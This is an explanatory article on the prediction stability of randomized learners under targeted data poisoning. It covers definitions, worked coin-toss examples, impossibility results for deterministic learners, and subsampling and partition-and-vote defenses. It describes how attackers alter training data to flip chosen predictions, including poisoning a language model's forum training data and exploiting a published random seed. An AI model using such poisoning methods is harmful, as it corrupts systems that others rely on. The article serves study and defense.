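# Prediction stability of randomized learners: how far a prediction can move when a few training examples change

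## What prediction stability measures

Prediction stability measures how likely a learning algorithm's answer about one new case is to change when somebody alters a few of its training examples. It is a concept in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules fitted to past data will do on future data. Later work builds on the definition that Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues gave in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022). They were studying attackers who tamper with training data, and they separated how often an algorithm is right without tampering from how easily tampering can change its answers. Nearly all the theorems about prediction stability concern binary classification, where every label is 0 or 1.

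Prediction stability is most obviously useful for defending a model against targeted data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to spoil the answer to one particular question. Hanneke and colleagues give the examples of a marketing campaign that wants a language model trained on shopping forums to associate its product with good experiences, and a loan applicant who gains access to the records used to train a bank's model. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real data sets. They found many of them vulnerable, and the more accurate ones were sometimes more vulnerable. Stability is also useful to a company that retrains its model every week on data that differ from last week's by a few corrected records, and wants a customer's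 result to stay the same unless something about the customer has changed. (Replicability is the stronger requirement that even an entirely fresh sample should lead to the same output.) Stability also matters for privacy, because an answer that visibly depends on one person's record reveals something about that person. Dagan and Feldman (2020), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, cite work in which outsiders who could only query a model inferred with high accuracy whether a given record was in its training data. Private prediction, the stricter guarantee for that case, limits how much any one example can shift the probability of any answer.

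### One input, n tosses

The simplest learning problem has a single input x. Its label is the toss of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability p, which the learner does not know. The learner sees n independent tosses and must predict the next one. The best strategy is to always predict the more likely side, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so the learner has to work out from the n tosses which side is more likely. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and builds up to the general theory.

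In the toy example, the n tosses are the sample S. In general, S is a list of n labelled examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, drawn independently from the same data source D. A learner is a procedure that takes a sample and returns a rule, which gives a label to every possible input. Taking the majority of the tosses is a learner that returns either "always 1" or "always 0".

A randomized learner also makes random choices, so the same sample can lead to different rules on different runs. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, give two common cases: training on a random draw from the examples, and starting a neural network from random weights. These random choices are usually called the learner's coins. They are separate from the coin tosses in the example, which make up the data. The learner's coins are private if whoever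 alters the data must do so before seeing how they fall, and public if that person can see them first.

Learning theory compares a learner with a class of rules fixed in advance. In the toy example, the class has two rules, "always 1" and "always 0". For numerical inputs, such as blood test results, a natural class is the thresholds. The rule with threshold t outputs 1 for values at or above t and 0 for values below it. A data source is realizable if some rule in the class makes no errors on it. The bent coin is realizable only when p is 0 or 1, in which case a single toss shows which rule is correct. The agnostic setting does not assume realizability. Labels may be noisy, or the class may contain no good rule, and the learner only has to come close to the best rule in the class.

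The excess error, α, is the learner's error minus the error of the best rule in the class. For example, with p = 0.6 and 101 tosses, the majority is the wrong side in about 2% of samples. The learner errs with probability 0.6 on those samples and 0.4 on the rest, so its average error is about 0.404 and its excess error is about 0.004. Definitions of the error guarantee differ between papers, which matters when comparing theorems. Chornomaz and colleagues average the excess error over samples, while Dagan and Feldman require it to stay below α on all but a small fraction of samples.

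The VC dimension, d, measures how rich a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1 because a single point can get either label, depending on t, but for two points a < b no threshold labels a as 1 and b as 0. The class for the bent coin also has d = 1. With d separate coins, each with its own bias, and every combination of guesses allowed, the dimension is d. Linear classifiers on m features, which split the space with a flat boundary, have dimension m + 1.

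### The worst change within a budget

Now let someone tamper with the sample. The budget η is the fraction of training examples that this person may alter, and altering an example means replacing it with any other example whatever: a new label, a new input, or both. With n = 101 and η = 0.05 the budget buys five replacements. With fewer than 1/η examples it does not buy even one, and the question is empty. Write B(S) for all the samples within budget of S, meaning those of the same length that differ from S in at most ηn places. For a deterministic learner L, the prediction stability of Hanneke and colleagues is

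λ = Pr( some S′ in B(S) has L(S′)(x) ≠ L(S)(x) ),

where the probability is over a sample S of size n and a test input x, both from D.

λ is an average over the random sample S and test point x, so an unusual sample or test point that makes the prediction easy to change adds to λ only in proportion to how often it occurs. For each pair of S and x, though, λ reflects the worst case. The pair counts if any permitted change to S would change the prediction at x, however unlikely that change would be by accident. The change can be chosen with x known, so different test points may call for different changes. If λ = 0.3, then for an average of 30% of test points, some altered sample flips the prediction at that point, but no single altered sample has to flip them all. The formula doesn't use the true label, so λ doesn't measure whether predictions are correct.

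A smaller λ means a more stable learner. At λ = 0 no change within the budget ever alters a prediction, and at λ = 1 some change always does. A value of λ means little without η, n and D. For example, when a learner takes the majority vote of 101 tosses and a tamperer can replace five, the tamperer can overturn the result exactly when the sample contains between 46 and 55 ones. λ is therefore 0.68 for a fair coin, about 0.15 if the probability p of a one is 0.6, and roughly 0.001 if p = 0.7. Only D differs between these cases, so a small λ for one favorable D is weak evidence of stability in general, and the useful theorems are those that hold for every D.

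### When the learner has coins of its own

With a randomized learner it is less clear what it means for a prediction to change, because two runs on the very same sample may already disagree. Chornomaz and colleagues put a probability where the yes-or-no question was:

λ = E( max over S′ in B(S) of Pr( A_r(S)(x) ≠ A_r(S′)(x) ) ).

Here E is the average over S and x, r is the learner's coins, and the inner probability is over r alone. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since there may be infinitely many S′.) If the learner uses no coins, the inner probability is 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

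The definition uses the same r for S and S′, though it could have drawn a fresh r for each. Suppose a learner ignores its data and answers by flipping a fair coin. With fresh coins for each run, its answers on S and S′ would disagree half the time even if S′ were identical to S. With the same coins they never disagree, as they should, since changing the training data has no effect on this learner. Elisseeff and colleagues made the same choice twenty years earlier for older kinds of stability, because a fresh draw adds instability that does not come from the change in the training data.

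The definition for private coins takes the maximum outside the probability, so the worst alteration may depend on S and x but not on the outcome of the coins. For public coins, the maximum is inside the probability, so the alteration may also depend on the coins, and λ is at least as large.

A randomized learner's accuracy at x depends only on q, the probability that it answers 1 at x after training on S. Hanneke and colleagues therefore model it as a deterministic learner that outputs q and has loss |q − y|, where y is the correct label. This loss equals the randomized learner's chance of being wrong. For any values of q, the learner can use the same random draw on two samples to make its answers differ as rarely as possible. It draws r once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and answers 1 if r is at most q. If q is 0.80 on S and 0.77 on S′, the answers differ only when r falls between those two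 numbers, which has probability 0.03. With independent draws, they would differ with probability 0.34, almost entirely because of the separate draws rather than the change in q. Sharing the draw in this way is called a coupling, and Chornomaz and colleagues use it in their learner.

The same λ can describe different situations. For a randomized learner, λ = 0.05 may mean that the tamperer fully controls the predictions on 5% of test points, or that the prediction on each point has a 5% chance of flipping. Only the first is possible for a deterministic learner.

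### Stability, clean error and error under attack

A defender cares in the end about the error under attack: the probability that the learner is wrong on a test example (x, y) after an attacker, who knows both x and y, has altered the sample in the worst way the budget allows. Call the error on untouched samples the clean error. For deterministic learners Hanneke and colleagues tie the three quantities together:

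max(λ, clean error) ≤ error under attack ≤ λ + clean error.

The paper omits the proof, which is short. A wrong answer under attack was either wrong before the attack or changed by it, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, the attacker may leave the sample alone, so the error under attack is at least the clean error. Any answer that can be changed from one label to the other also counts as an error under attack, because one of the two answers is wrong whatever the true label is, and the attacker can choose the sample that produces it.

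For the majority vote on 101 tosses with p = 0.6, λ is 0.15 and the clean error is 0.40, so the error under attack must lie between 0.40 and 0.55. When the next toss is a 1, the attacker needs a majority for 0, which is within reach in 15% of samples. When it is a 0, the attacker needs a majority for 1, which is within reach in practically every sample. The exact error under attack is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.49. Subtracting the best rule's error from both sides of the upper bound gives the form that theorists mostly use, in which the excess error under attack is at most λ plus the clean excess error. Here, that means 0.09 ≤ 0.154. This form lets one work on stability and accuracy separately, then add the two terms.

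The upper half of the inequality carries over trivially to randomized learners, but the lower half fails unless the coins are coupled. Chornomaz and colleagues call both halves trivial. Suppose a learner flips one fair bit b, then answers b if the first label in its sample is 1 and the opposite of b if that label is 0. Its answer is a fair coin flip whatever the sample, so no attack can move its error away from 1/2. Yet flipping the first label always reverses the answer for the same b, so λ = 1, and the lower half would put the error under attack at 1. If the learner instead draws r uniformly and answers 1 when r is at most q, its probability of answering 1, then λ drops to 0 and the inequality holds again. Their upper bound on the error still holds, because it needs only the upper half. But a large λ alone does not prove a randomized learner vulnerable, since it may only reflect how the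 learner uses its coins.

A small λ does not prove that a learner is useful. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a learner that always predicts 0. Its λ is 0 at any budget, the lowest possible value, but on a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9 it is wrong 90% of the time, with or without an attacker. The majority vote on 101 tosses of the same coin also has a λ of nearly 0 at a budget of 5%, and it is wrong only 10% of the time. Any claim of stability should therefore include the clean error.

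### Uniform stability, the older notion

Stability is a much older idea in learning theory than targeted poisoning. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, wanted to bound how far a learner's error on its own training data can stray from its error on new data, and their strongest tool was uniform stability. A learner has it at level β if deleting any one example, from any sample whatever, changes the loss at any point by at most β. Replacing an example is a deletion followed by an insertion, and costs at most 2β. For classifiers with coins, Dagan and Feldman state it directly in terms of replacement. A learner is γ-uniformly stable if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, any input x and any label y,

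Pr( A(S)(x) = y ) ≤ Pr( A(S′)(x) = y ) + γ.

The probability is only over the learner's coins, with no assumed distribution over the data. The definition compares only probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether the two runs share their coins.

The theorem that made the notion popular guarantees, for losses between 0 and 1 and n examples, that with probability at least 1 − δ the true error exceeds the training error by at most 2β + (4nβ + 1)√(ln(1/δ)/2n). With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/n, this bound is about 0.06. With β = 0.01 it is about 4.9, which is uninformative because the difference cannot exceed 1. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) opens with this problem, noting that the bound fails once β reaches 1/√n, which is 0.01 here.

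Uniform stability is stricter than prediction stability in that it covers every sample and test point, including those that D would never produce, while λ averages over typical ones. It is weaker in that only one example changes, rather than ηn at once. If the examples are changed one at a time, each change moves the probability of an answer by at most γ, so with coupled coins λ ≤ ηnγ. For n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, a hundred examples change, so γ = 0.0001 gives λ ≤ 0.01. With γ = 0.01 the bound is λ ≤ 1, which every learner satisfies.

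A small λ does not imply a small γ. The majority vote on 101 tosses has λ of roughly 0.001 when p = 0.7, but γ = 1, because a sample with 51 ones and 50 zeros is possible and replacing a single one with a zero reverses the vote. A defender concerned about changes to some share of a large training set needs to know λ at that share. Someone who must give a guarantee to each individual in the data needs γ, because λ is an average over typical samples.

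Several weaker notions lie between them. Ross and Bagnell (2011), in *Stability Conditions for Online Learnability*, rank the common deletion-based notions from the strongest, which must hold on every sample, to the weakest, which need only hold on average. They warn that stability under deletion and stability under replacement are not comparable in general. Hypothesis stability, a typical deletion-based notion, measures how much the loss changes when a fixed training example is deleted, averaged over random samples and test points. Hanneke and colleagues compare their own notion with a close relative of hypothesis stability, in which a fresh random example replaces the fixed one. Their notion instead lets an attacker see x before choosing which examples to replace, and the attacker can replace many.

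The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, shows how much this matters. Elisseeff and colleagues prove that its hypothesis stability is at most 1/n, so with a thousand examples, deleting a given one changes the loss by at most 0.001 on average. But someone who knows x can change the prediction by replacing a single example with x itself, labelled with the opposite class, because the rule will copy that label. So λ = 1 as soon as the budget allows one replacement.

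Bousquet and Elisseeff saw that uniform stability is useless for a deterministic classifier scored simply as right or wrong. Each answer either changes or stays the same, so β can only be 0 or 1. If β is 0, the learner returns the same rule whatever it trains on, because n single replacements can turn any sample into any other, and none of them may change an answer. They therefore studied classifiers that compute a real number and use its sign as the label, and measured the stability of that number. Randomized classifiers also avoid the problem, because their probabilities can change by small amounts. If a learner answers 1 with probability 0.80 after training on one sample and 0.77 after training on a neighbouring one, its prediction has moved by 0.03.

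## Why random choices make a prediction steadier

Suppose all n examples in a sample have the same input x and the label 1, and someone changes the labels to 0 one at a time. Any useful learner predicts 1 at x before the first change and 0 after the last. A deterministic learner can only predict 0 or 1, so at some step changing a single label reverses its prediction, however large n is. A randomized learner can predict 1 with a probability q that falls gradually from 1 to 0, by just 1/n at each step.

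The simplest learner whose prediction changes gradually draws one training example at random and copies its label. If 6,000 of 10,000 labels are 1, it answers 1 with probability 0.6, and altering one label moves that probability by 0.0001. Suppose all n labels start at 0 and are changed to 1 one at a time. A learner that is right at both ends must move its probability of answering 1 from 0 to 1 in n steps, so at least one step must be 1/n or larger, and its uniform stability γ cannot be below 1/n. However, copying a random label is not very accurate. If a coin lands on 1 with probability 0.75, a random training toss differs from the test toss with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, while always answering 1 is wrong only 25% of the time. The excess error of 0.125 stays the same however many tosses the learner has. A good learner has to spread the change in its prediction over many steps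 and still give the right answer with high probability when the data clearly favor one label.

### Ten thousand tosses, a hundred of them alterable

The coin problem shows how much random choices can steady a prediction. Suppose an attacker who knows how the test toss landed replaces 100 of n = 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, so that η = 0.01. The number of ones has mean 5,000 and standard deviation √(10,000 × ¼) = 50, so the attacker can shift the count by up to 100, or two standard deviations.

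The first learner is deterministic. It predicts the majority of all 10,000 tosses and answers 1 in a tie. The attacker can force a 1 whenever the sample has at least 4,900 ones, and a 0 whenever it has at most 5,099. Both are possible in about 95% of samples, so in those samples the attacker can always make the learner wrong. In the other 5%, the attacker can't change the prediction, and the learner is wrong half the time. The error under attack is therefore close to 98%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. With the same 1% budget, more data makes the error larger. With a million tosses, the attacker has 10,000 replacements against a standard deviation of 500, and can practically always force the wrong answer.

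A learner can instead draw 101 of the 10,000 tosses at random, out of the attacker's sight, and answer with the majority of those. Chornomaz and colleagues suggest a subsample of about this size, 1/η. On a sample with 5,000 ones, the learner answers 1 with probability 0.50. If the attacker turns 100 zeros into ones, each drawn toss is a 1 with probability 0.51, and the learner answers 1 with probability 0.58. The increase is small because the 101 drawn tosses contain about one altered toss on average, and one altered toss decides the vote only if the other 100 split 50 to 50, which has a probability of about 0.08. The error under attack falls from 98% to about 58%.

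The number of tosses in the vote controls a trade-off between λ and the clean excess error, which is the excess error when nobody tampers. The table gives λ on a fair coin, for the same budget of 100 in 10,000, and the clean excess error on whichever coin is worst for the learner.

| Tosses drawn for the vote | λ on a fair coin | Worst clean excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| 21 | 0.04 | 0.037 |
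| 101 | 0.08 | 0.017 |
| 1,001 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| all 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

For a vote of k tosses, with k well below n, a normal approximation gives λ of about 0.8η√k and a worst-case excess error without an attack of about 0.17/√k. The sum of the two bounds the excess error under attack. This bound is smallest when k is near 0.2/η, where it is roughly 0.74√η. At η = 0.01, that means 21 tosses and an excess error of at most about 0.074. Neither the best k nor the bound depends on n, so collecting more tosses does not help unless the attacker's share of them shrinks. Chornomaz and colleagues derive the same rate, O(√η), and prove that no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

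### Every deterministic learner has a bad coin

Hanneke and colleagues prove that no deterministic learner does better than the plain majority vote. For every deterministic learner and every class with at least two rules, there is a data source on which an attacker with a budget of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, can force an error close to 1. The source produces a single input, one on which two rules in the class disagree, and labels it by tossing a coin. The proof shows that some bias of the coin makes the attack work.

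Let a(p) be the probability that the learner answers 1 when it trains on n tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with probability p. If the learner answers 0 after seeing only ones, or 1 after seeing only zeros, then it fails on a coin that always lands the same way, even without an attack. Otherwise a(0) = 0 and a(1) = 1. Since a(p) is a polynomial in p, it is continuous and equals 1/2 at some bias p*. This is the path argument again, but the coin's bias changes instead of the labels.

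At the bias p*, the samples on which the learner answers 1 have total probability 1/2, as do those on which it answers 0. By Talagrand's inequality, if a set of samples has probability 1/2, then all samples except a fraction of at most 2e^(−b²/n) can be moved into the set by changing at most b tosses. So nearly every sample is a short distance from one that produces a 1 and from one that produces a 0, and the attacker picks whichever is wrong. With n = 10,000, 200 changes are enough for at least 96% of samples, and 315 are enough for 99.99%. These figures hold for any deterministic learner.

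Hanneke and colleagues write that an attack can raise the error to at least twice that of the best rule, while Chornomaz and colleagues write of an "error close to 1". The two descriptions agree when the best rule's error is near one half, as it is for a learner that switches its answer at 50% ones, like the majority vote. A learner that answers 1 only when at least 70% of the tosses are ones has its bad coin near p* = 0.7. The best rule errs 30% of the time there, so an error near 1 is more than three times as much. Switching at one half is the best a deterministic learner can do, and even then the attack doubles the error. With a further budget of η′, the attacker can also force an error close to 1 on a coin whose bias is η′ further from one half, by first altering tosses until they look like tosses of the coin with bias p*. The best rule's error on that coin is at most 1/2 − η′.

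The theorem shows only that each learner has at least one bad source, and other sources may be safe. For example, 100 replacements would almost never change a majority vote on 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9. Hanneke and colleagues also construct a deterministic learner whose error under attack is at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term of order dη. That is a reasonable guarantee if the best rule errs 1% of the time, but it may be worthless if the labels are noisy and the best rule errs 30% of the time.

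A deterministic learner with a(p*) = 1/2 always answers 1 on half the samples and always answers 0 on the rest. A randomized learner can have the same average while answering 1 with probability about one half on almost every sample, as the learner that votes on 101 random tosses does for a fair coin. An attacker therefore gains little by moving from one sample to a nearby one. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomness could make agnostic learning possible against such an attacker, and Chornomaz and colleagues proved three years later that it does, for every class of finite VC dimension.

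When the data are realizable, a learner can keep its error under attack low without random choices. A realizable coin always lands the same way, so its 10,000 tosses all agree, and replacing 100 of them leaves a vote of 9,900 to 100. For a general class, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a deterministic learner, which splits the sample into blocks and lets the resulting rules vote, has error under attack of at most 42dη on every realizable source. This is consistent with the path argument. A deterministic learner still jumps somewhere between all ones and all zeros, so γ = 1, but a realizable source rarely produces a sample near the jump, and λ depends only on the samples that the source produces. A small γ requires random choices even when the data are realizable.

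### One threshold for every sample

Chornomaz and colleagues use the coupling described earlier to turn any randomized learner A into a second learner, B. B makes a single draw r and answers 1 at a point when r is at most q, the probability that A answers 1 there. B therefore gives each answer with the same probability as A at every point, so its clean error is the same.

B's answers on two samples differ with probability |q − q′|, where q and q′ are A's probabilities of answering 1 on each sample. No other way of sharing coins gives less disagreement. For example, if A answers 1 with probability 0.58 on one sample and 0.50 on the other, then however the coins are shared, at least 8% of the draws must give 1 on the first sample and 0 on the second.

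B requires the probability q, which cannot be determined from a single run of A. For a vote on random tosses, q can be calculated with a formula. For other learners, one can run A many times and use the share of runs that predict 1, and a thousand runs estimate q with a standard error of at most 0.016. B may also return a rule outside the original class. Suppose the class consists of intervals, and A picks either the interval from 0 to 1 or the interval from 2 to 3, with equal probability. Then q is 0.5 on both intervals and 0 in the gap between them, so whenever r is at most 0.5, B answers 1 on both intervals and 0 in the gap, which no single interval does. This matters to anyone who needs a rule of a particular form, for instance because it is easy to explain. B needs very little randomness, since rounding r to ten binary digits changes each probability by less than 0.001. *The Role of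 Randomness in Stability* (2025) addresses the harder question of how many random bits replicability requires.

The earlier bound for a γ-uniformly stable learner, λ ≤ ηnγ, holds for B and is nearly exact for the coin vote. The learner draws 101 of the 10,000 tosses. Replacing one toss can change the vote only if the learner draws that toss (probability 0.0101) and the other hundred drawn tosses are tied (probability at most 0.08). So γ is about 0.0008, and a hundred replacements give λ ≤ 0.08, which agrees with the direct calculation.

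Any other training method that runs on a random subset of k examples could replace the vote. Dagan and Feldman describe this as a well-known way to gain stability. Since the learner draws a given example with probability k/n, its γ is at most k/n whatever the method does with the subset. For k = 101 and n = 10,000, this gives λ ≤ 100 × 0.0101, which is more than 1 and therefore uninformative. A direct count lowers the bound only to 0.64, the probability that the subset contains at least one of the 100 altered examples, because a method that is sensitive to single examples, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, may change its answer each time it does. The coin vote does eight times better because a single altered toss seldom decides it. Chornomaz and colleagues point out that training methods in general lack this insensitivity to single examples, so they instead choose a rule at random, with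 weights that depend on its training error.

Plain subsampling works when the attacker controls a tiny share of the data. Suppose he can alter ten examples in a million and the learner trains on a random thousand. The subset then contains an altered example with probability about 1%, so λ is at most about 0.01 for any training method, and the learner still has a thousand examples to learn from. Gao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If some learner that always returns rules from the class can learn the class from realizable data, then some learner of this type can still do so when an attacker who cannot see the learner's random choices alters a number of examples that grows more slowly than n.

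*Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) recounts a 2010 theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that covers a much broader class of learning problems than classification. They proved that a problem is learnable exactly when it can be learned by a randomized algorithm that is stable when any one example is replaced and whose training error approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows. According to Dagan and Feldman, the 2010 proof that learnability implies stability relies on training on random subsets or averaging over disjoint ones.

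### When the attacker can see the coins

Everything so far assumes private coins, meaning that the attacker cannot see the learner's random choices. This is a strong assumption in practice, because many teams publish the random seed of a training run so that others can reproduce it. Gao and colleagues treat an attacker who sees the coins as the standard case and call one who doesn't "weak".

With public coins, the attacker knows which 101 random tosses the learner will draw for its vote, so he can alter only those. He needs at most 51 replacements to get the majority he wants, and he has 100, so the learner is always wrong. Its 58% error under attack holds only if the draw is hidden.

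The same learner, rebuilt with a common threshold, does not have this weakness. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learner A there is a learner B whose error against an attacker who sees the coins is no larger than A's error against an attacker who does not. The result holds for every data source, sample size and budget, and B is the threshold construction. Suppose the correct answer is 1, and let q_min be the lowest probability of answering 1 among all samples within the attacker's budget. (If no sample attains this value exactly, some come arbitrarily close.) An attacker who cannot see r picks the sample with probability q_min, and the learner is wrong with probability 1 − q_min. An attacker who can see r succeeds only if r is larger than q on some sample in reach. This happens exactly when r is larger than q_min, which also has probability 1 − q_min. Seeing r does not help because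 the best sample for the attacker is the same whatever r is. When the correct answer is 0, the same reasoning applies to the highest probability in reach.

For example, in a sample of 10,000 tosses with 5,000 ones, the attacker can move q anywhere between 0.42 and 0.58 by replacing 100 tosses. If the test toss is a 1, the attack succeeds when r is above 0.42, so the error under attack is 58%, whether or not the attacker sees r.

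This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, in which the attacker chooses the data source after seeing the finished learner. Here the source is fixed before r is drawn, and the attacker sees r only afterwards. Once r is public, B is a deterministic learner, and every deterministic learner has a bad coin, but which coin is bad depends on r. With r = 0.3, for instance, B answers 1 exactly when the sample contains at least about 4,740 ones, so a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.474 is bad for it. If the source is a fair coin, a typical sample has around 5,000 ones, which is 260 above that cutoff, and an attacker with 100 replacements cannot reach it. The cutoff is within reach only when r is between 0.42 and 0.58, which happens 16% of the time.

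The theorem concerns the error under attack. Public coins do not increase that error, because the correct label already determines which way the attacker wants to push, but they can increase λ. With private coins, the attacker must decide whether to push the probability up or down before r is known, so λ on this sample is 0.08. With public coins, the attacker can see r first and push in whichever direction crosses it, which doubles λ to 0.16. In general, the common threshold limits the increase to a factor of two.

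The guarantee holds only if the data source is fixed before r is drawn. If a company draws r once, publishes it and keeps it for years, the guarantee lapses if outsiders can influence the real data during that time, and not only the company's copy. The guarantee is also an average over r. In the fair-coin example, a single draw of r gives the attacker control of essentially every prediction with a probability of about 16%, and of essentially none otherwise. Drawing a fresh r for each test point gives the same average without the risk of losing control of every prediction at once.

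### Hedging against untargeted corruption

Randomness also helps against an attacker who corrupts the training data without knowing the test point, though the gain is smaller. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) determines the smallest achievable error, measured against the true labels, for several kinds of corruption when some rule in the class labels the clean data perfectly. If an attacker may alter any fraction η of the sample, a learner that returns a deterministic rule cannot guarantee an error below 2η. A learner that returns a randomized rule can guarantee 1.5η, or η if it knows the distribution of the inputs. Under malicious noise, each example is independently replaced with probability η by anything the attacker chooses. Randomization halves the best guaranteed error in this case, which is η/(1 − η) for a deterministic rule. For η = 0.1, the error drops from about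 0.11 to 0.056.

Most of the gain from random choices can be seen on a single input. Suppose an attacker can relabel a fraction η = 0.05 of the examples, and two candidate rules differ on just one input, which makes up 10% of the data. The attacker uses his whole budget to relabel half of the examples with that input, so the sample looks the same whichever candidate is true. A deterministic rule has to pick one label for that input, and if it picks the wrong one, it errs on 10% of the data. A rule that flips a fair coin there errs on 5% of the data on average, whichever candidate is true.

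Blanc also proves that a random mixture of rules from the class isn't enough to reach these errors. The learner for malicious noise mixes majority votes of up to seven rules, so it leaves the class, as the threshold construction can. The only obstacle for deterministic rules is frequent inputs like the one in the example. If no input carries much of the probability, the learner can flip the coin once for each input during training and keep the results. The rule it returns is deterministic and has nearly the same error, because lucky and unlucky flips average out over many inputs. This fails on a source that produces one input over and over, like the coin sources in the impossibility theorem, because there is only one flip.

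## Stabilizing an existing training method by splitting the data and voting

Controlling which examples each training run receives can make an existing training method's predictions more stable without changing the method. These techniques use the method as a black box, so they apply equally to linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks, and their guarantees don't depend on what the method does with its examples.

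### Training on part of the data

The learner splits the n examples into k equal parts, trains a model on each, and answers with the prediction of one model picked at random. Replacing one training example affects only one model, which is picked with probability 1/k, so the probability of any answer moves by at most 1/k. If the training method has uniform stability γ, the affected model's probabilities move by at most γ, and the learner's by at most γ/k. Stability improves k-fold, but each model trains on only n/k examples, so keeping the original accuracy takes k times as much data. For example, if a method needs 1,000 examples to be accurate enough, the learner needs 100,000 examples, split into k = 100 parts, to be equally accurate with uniform stability 0.01.

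The learner uses only one of the k models, so it can train just that one on a random subset of n/k examples. Training all k models and reporting the share that predict 1 takes more computation, but the result doesn't depend on which model the learner picks. That share also moves by at most 1/k when one example changes. For a class of VC dimension d and realizable data, either variant needs on the order of d/(γα) examples, according to Dagan and Feldman.

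If an attacker alters b examples, up to b of the k models can change, so λ is at most b/k. Using more parts keeps λ small but may leave each part too small to learn from. Gao and colleagues balance these effects by training on a random subset of √(n/b) examples, which contains an altered example with probability at most √(b/n). If the training method needs 1,000 examples, the full dataset must contain a million examples for every one that the attacker can alter.

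### Stable partition and vote

A majority vote can use the data much better than a random pick. Suppose an attacker controls 100 of 700 models. A random pick lands on one of them with probability 1/7. If nearly all of the other 600 models are right, though, the attacker's 100 votes make no difference. The stable partition and vote algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues relies on this. Given a training method and a budget η, it has three steps:

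1. Cut the sample, in order, into about 7ηn blocks of about 1/(7η) examples each.
2. Train one model on each block.
3. Answer every question with the majority vote of the models.

With n = 100,000 and 100 alterations, η is 0.001 and there are 700 blocks of about 143 examples. Each alteration lies in one block, so the attacker can affect at most 100 blocks. Overturning a correct answer takes at least 350 wrong votes, so at least 250 of the 600 models trained on unaltered blocks must also be wrong.

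To prove that this rarely happens, let e be the training method's average error on a clean sample the size of one block. Before the attack, every block is such a sample, so the expected share of wrong models on a random test point is at most e. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean e reaches c with probability at most e/c, so at least a sixth of the models are wrong with probability at most 6e. The attacker can alter examples in at most a sixth of the blocks (a seventh, before the number of blocks is rounded to a whole number). If fewer than a sixth of the models were wrong before the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, and the majority vote is still correct. The error under attack is therefore at most 6e, for any training method and any data source.

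For realizable data, Hanneke and colleagues use the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, as the training method. It treats the m training inputs and the test input as one set of m + 1 points. It chooses labels so that if each point in turn were the test input, at most d of the m + 1 predictions would be wrong. Its average error is therefore at most d/(m + 1). With m at least 1/(7η), this is at most 7dη, and the error under attack is at most 6 × 7dη = 42dη. The learner is deterministic, so λ cannot exceed the error under attack and is also at most 42dη. The section on costs covers a lower bound showing that no learner can improve on dη by more than a constant factor.

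In the example with 700 blocks, the bound is 4.2% for thresholds, which have d = 1. For linear classifiers on ten features, which have d = 11, it is 46%, barely better than guessing. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, and counting directly gives a better bound for this example. The attack can succeed only if at least 250 of the 700 models were already wrong. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most 2.8e, or 1.9% for thresholds.

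The actual error can be much lower still. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each model places its threshold midway between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1 in its block. A model trained on one block then errs on about 0.35% of inputs. The attack can succeed only on inputs that a model trained on a clean block gets wrong at least 36% of the time. These lie very close to the true threshold and make up about 0.24% of all inputs. When nobody attacks, the vote is less accurate than one model trained on all 100,000 examples, erring on about 0.01% of inputs compared with 0.0005%.

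The vote of several rules usually lies outside the class, which is a problem for anyone who needs a single linear classifier, for example. Hanneke and colleagues give a variant that returns a rule from the class. For linear classifiers, there is always a single classifier that matches the majority vote on every input where fewer than 1/d of the rules disagree with the majority. The variant uses more and smaller blocks, about 5dηn of them, so that on most inputs the share of rules that disagree stays below 1/(2d) even after an attack. Its error under attack is at most 20d³η. With two features (d = 3) and η = 0.0001, the bound is 5.4%, compared with 1.3% for the plain vote.

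### How large the blocks should be

Larger blocks make each model more accurate, but they leave fewer models, so the same number of alterations can affect a larger share of the votes. With K blocks and b alterations, the argument above bounds the error under attack by e/(1/2 − b/K), where e depends on the block size n/K. The table gives the bound for thresholds with 100,000 examples and 100 alterations.

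| Blocks | Examples per block | Untouched models that must be wrong | Bound on the error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 0 | none |
| 250 | 400 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 250 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 700 | 143 | 250 | 1.9% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 900 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,900 | 19% |

With 200 blocks, the attacker can control half the votes. With 10,000, he has almost no influence, but each block has only ten examples, too few to train a good model. The bound is lowest, at about 16dη, with four blocks per alteration. Training methods that need more data than thresholds require do better with fewer, larger blocks, as long as there are more than two blocks per alteration.

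The best block size depends on η and not on n. If the attacker's share stays at 0.1%, a company with a hundred million examples should still train each model on a few hundred. Few modern training methods produce a useful model from 143 examples, which severely limits splitting and voting in practice. Before adopting it, one can train a model on a clean block of the intended size and measure its error e. If e is above about one in six, the general bound of 6e guarantees nothing.

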